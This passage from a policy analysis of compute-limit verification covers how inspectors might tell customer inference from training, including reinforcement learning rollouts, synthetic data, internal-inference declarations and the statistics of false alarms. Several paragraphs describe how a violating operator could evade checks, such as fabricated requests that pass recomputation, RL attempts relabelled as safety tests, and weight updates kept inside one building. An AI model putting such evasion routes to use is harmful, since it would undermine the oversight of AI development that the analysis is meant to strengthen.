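| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

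MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts when they went public, so their figures are the most reliable. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's figures from press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. The table also covers whole companies, any of which could have a data centre used only to serve customers.

Anthropic's filing for a share sale gives newer totals of $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure costs and $16.286 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that less than a third of the computing bill went on serving customers.

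Revenue can be misleading evidence of how busy the chips are with customers. Anthropic's revenue was 1.8 times its whole computing bill, so an inspector who compared only those two totals might have concluded that paying customers could easily account for every chip.

A large research share is not evidence of a large training run either. Epoch AI found that the final training runs of released models made up a small part of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. An agreement might permit most of those experiments, but an honest laboratory could struggle to explain what each chip was doing at a given hour.

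### Reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference

One common version of reinforcement learning works like this:

1. Engineers choose a task with an answer that software can check, such as a mathematics problem or a program that has to pass a set of tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at the task. This is ordinary inference, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
3. A program, or sometimes another model, scores each attempt.
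4. The training software subtracts the average score for that task from each attempt's score. If 4 of 16 attempts are right (1 point each) and 12 are wrong (0 points), the average is 0.25. The right attempts then get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
5. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the above-average attempts more likely and those in the others less likely.
6. The machines that write attempts load the new weights, and the cycle starts again.

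The weights change only in the fifth step. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers often discard such groups, so each useful update requires even more inference.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect's report on training a 32-billion-parameter model, describes a clear example of this division of labour. Volunteers' machines in different places generated the attempts, and a central cluster updated the weights. Each round used 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 4,096 in all. Inference took about 4.5 times as much computing as the updates, or roughly 82% of the total. For the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, the company used up to 512 H200 chips and again ran inference and updates on separate machines.

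A site that only generated attempts for such a project could truthfully declare that it did inference. It would also pass recomputation, because the declared model had generated the recorded text. Prime Intellect ran a related check to catch contributors who used the wrong model. If the project paid for the attempts, the site would also have a real customer with its own records.

The site's incoming traffic might still reveal its role in training, because the site needs new weights after each update. In INTELLECT-2, the weights came to about 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to distribute. If each attempt were 10,000 tokens long (an assumption), a whole round of attempts would be only about 160 megabytes of text. The site would receive nearly 400 times as much data as it sent. The same large download would recur every round, whereas an ordinary service doesn't need to replace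 its model several times a day.

This clue disappears if the machines that update the weights are in the same building, because the new weights never cross its boundary. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a data centre so that model weights cannot leave it, then monitoring the building closely. This rule would force an operator to keep both halves of the process in that building, where inspectors could look for the updates by tapping the internal links.

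The split between attempts and updates also affects how much computing a limit on training allows. If an agreement counted only the updates, a run at the draft's cap of 10^23 FLOP for further training could use another 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for its attempts, at INTELLECT-2's ratio. Inspectors would then be searching for less than a fifth of the computing that the project used.

### Synthetic training data

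Synthetic data is text that one model generates and developers use to train another. The first model answers a large set of questions, software removes the bad answers, and developers train the second model on the rest. This process resembles reinforcement learning, but the model that generates the text need not change, so the site running it doesn't need to receive new weights. The text can be finished months before training starts.

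DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes using about 800,000 examples, mostly written with R1's help, to train six smaller models effectively. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens (an illustrative figure), they would total four billion tokens. The public service that DeepSeek described in February 2025 generated that many in about 34 minutes, and one of its servers could have generated them in a little over three days.

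No token count is accurate enough to detect this. Larger projects would be more visible, since a trillion tokens of synthetic text would take six days of that service's entire output. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will devote about 20% of its computing to synthetic data in 2027. If the forecast is roughly right, that share would be inference done only to produce training data.

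The purpose of an answer can also change after the model has written it. A genuine customer may ask for help with a real spreadsheet and rate the answer highly, and the company may later add the conversation to its training data. No test at the time could have revealed this use, because nobody had decided on it yet.

### Declaring internal inference separately

An operator could report internal inference as its own category instead of including it with customer service. The rules for that category might be:

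- The operator lists chip-hours and tokens separately for staff tools, safety tests, reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic data.
- It keeps hashed records of this work as it does for customers, including requests that never leave the building.
- Any output that developers use for training counts towards the computing limit of that training run, even if the model first wrote it for a customer.
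- A site declared as a customer service may use only a fixed share of its chips for internal work.

These rules would help the honest laboratory most. Inspectors would no longer take its agents' work as a sign of missing customers, and they could use recomputation to check that the declared work took place. Inspectors would also need the more expensive taps on internal links, because a gateway at the boundary misses requests between machines in the same building.

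The rules would be less effective against a determined violator. Inspectors can trace the data in a declared training run back to its source, but a secret run has no declaration to start from. But inference alone never changes a model's weights, so a violator still needs machines somewhere to update them. Inspectors would still have to find those machines through chip registers and physical measurements.

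Companies would object that the category exposes their research. A rival could infer from a sudden rise in reinforcement learning that a new method was working, and the tasks themselves may have taken months to design. Forlini reports that Anthropic raises a similar worry in its prospectus, warning that its cloud suppliers, some of which are also its competitors, could learn about its computing needs and use that knowledge in their own strategies.

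The objection is stronger for details than for totals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its computing, and gives a snapshot of its figures. The company also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. At least one leading developer therefore seems willing to reveal broad categories. However, the arrangement is voluntary, the company chooses what to measure, and a state laboratory might refuse to reveal even broad categories.

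A reasonable compromise would be to give inspectors broad ranges for each site and keep the tasks and answers inside the secure facility. Wider ranges protect more secrets but make it easier to mislabel work. For example, an operator could describe attempts for a forbidden training run as safety tests, which also involve giving a model many tasks and scoring the results.

### Why most flagged sites could be honest

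Even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag honest sites if violators are rare. Suppose 5% of 1,000 sites violate the agreement, and a test flags 90% of violators and 10% of honest sites. It would flag 45 of the 50 violators and 95 of the 950 honest sites. Only 45 of the 140 flagged sites, or 32%, would be violators. The general formula is:

share of flagged sites that violate = *v* × *d* ÷ (*v* × *d* + (1 − *v*) × *f*)

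Here *v* is the share of all sites that violate, *d* is the share of violators that the test flags, and *f* is the share of honest sites that it flags. If only 1% of sites violated, the result would fall to 8%.

If inspectors gave the 140 flagged sites a second test with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag about 40 of the 45 violators but only 9 or 10 of the 95 honest sites. The share of violators among flagged sites would rise to 81%. However, requiring a site to fail both tests would miss 9 or 10 of the 50 violators, while the first test alone misses 5.

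| Rule for flagging a site | Violators flagged, of 50 | Honest sites flagged, of 950 | Violators among flagged sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one test | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Fails both, independent errors | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Fails either, independent errors | 49.5 | 180.5 | 22% |
| Fails both, most honest failures share a cause | 40.5 | 78 | 34% |

Inspectors could reasonably question sites that fail one test and penalize only those that fail both, particularly after what happened at Al Shifa. Reducing false alarms can help as much as adding a test. If clearer declarations cut the share of honest sites that fail from 10% to 1%, a single test would give a result of 83%.

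#### When a second test adds almost nothing

The last row of the table shows what happens when honest sites fail both tests for the same reason. A new service with few customers will have too little traffic, too few payments and too few app installs. All three follow from the lack of customers, so an inspector who counts them as separate pieces of evidence would overstate the case against the site. The row assumes that 76 of the 95 honest sites that failed the first test fail the second for the same reason, and that 10% of the other 19 fail it by chance. The second test then raises the share of violators among the sites that fail only from 32% to 34%.

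Repeating a test every month has the same weakness. A laboratory that mainly serves its own agents will still do so next month, and a backup site will still have little traffic.

Violators are also more likely to pass every test when the tests' errors are correlated. Suppose three tests each miss 10% of violators. If the errors were independent, only one violator in 1,000 would pass all three. But a violator can invent requests and have the declared model actually answer them, and this traffic can pass byte counts, timing tests and recomputation together. If this method accounted for every miss, 10% of violators would pass all three tests, and the second and third tests would catch no one the first had missed.

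The six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose are independent enough that one trick would struggle to defeat them all, but an honest site could still fail several of them for the same reason. At a laboratory full of AI agents, a network tap would show few customers, a power meter would show busy chips, and an employee might truthfully say that most of the work was secret research. All three reports would sound alarming but have the same innocent explanation.

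Inspectors should therefore choose the second test based on why an honest site might have failed the first. If the operator says it has no customers yet, they can check whether the spare chips are idle. If it says its agents are using the chips, inspectors can recompute a sample of the agents' requests, since a power reading would not help much.

### Recording what normal work looks like

Inspectors could also reduce false alarms by learning what each site's normal work looks like. Scher and Thiergart suggest temporary access to the code. During that access, inspectors could confirm what each job was and record the signals it produced, such as its power use. After the access ended, they would compare new measurements with this baseline.

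The recordings would be more useful than general examples of training and inference because they would come from the site's own work and have reliable labels. An unusual but honest laboratory would be compared with its own recordings instead of with a typical chatbot service. Nobody has measured how much this would help, but if using the recordings as baselines cut the share of honest sites that fail from 10% to 2%, without missing more violators, the share of flagged sites that are violators would rise from 32% to 70%.

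Temporary access is also easier to accept than permanent access, though inspectors would still see valuable code during the visit. They would have to return whenever the operator installed new chips or made major changes to its software, which at a laboratory could be every few weeks. A baseline is also reliable only if the operator runs honest work during the visit, as Kimpson's experiment with supply current showed.

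Reinforcement learning would remain hard to detect even with a perfect baseline. Suppose inspectors record power readings while a laboratory's model solves programming problems in an approved safety test. A month later, the same model solves similar problems on the same chips, but the operator sends the answers to a forbidden training run. The new power readings would match the baseline because only the destination of the answers would be different.
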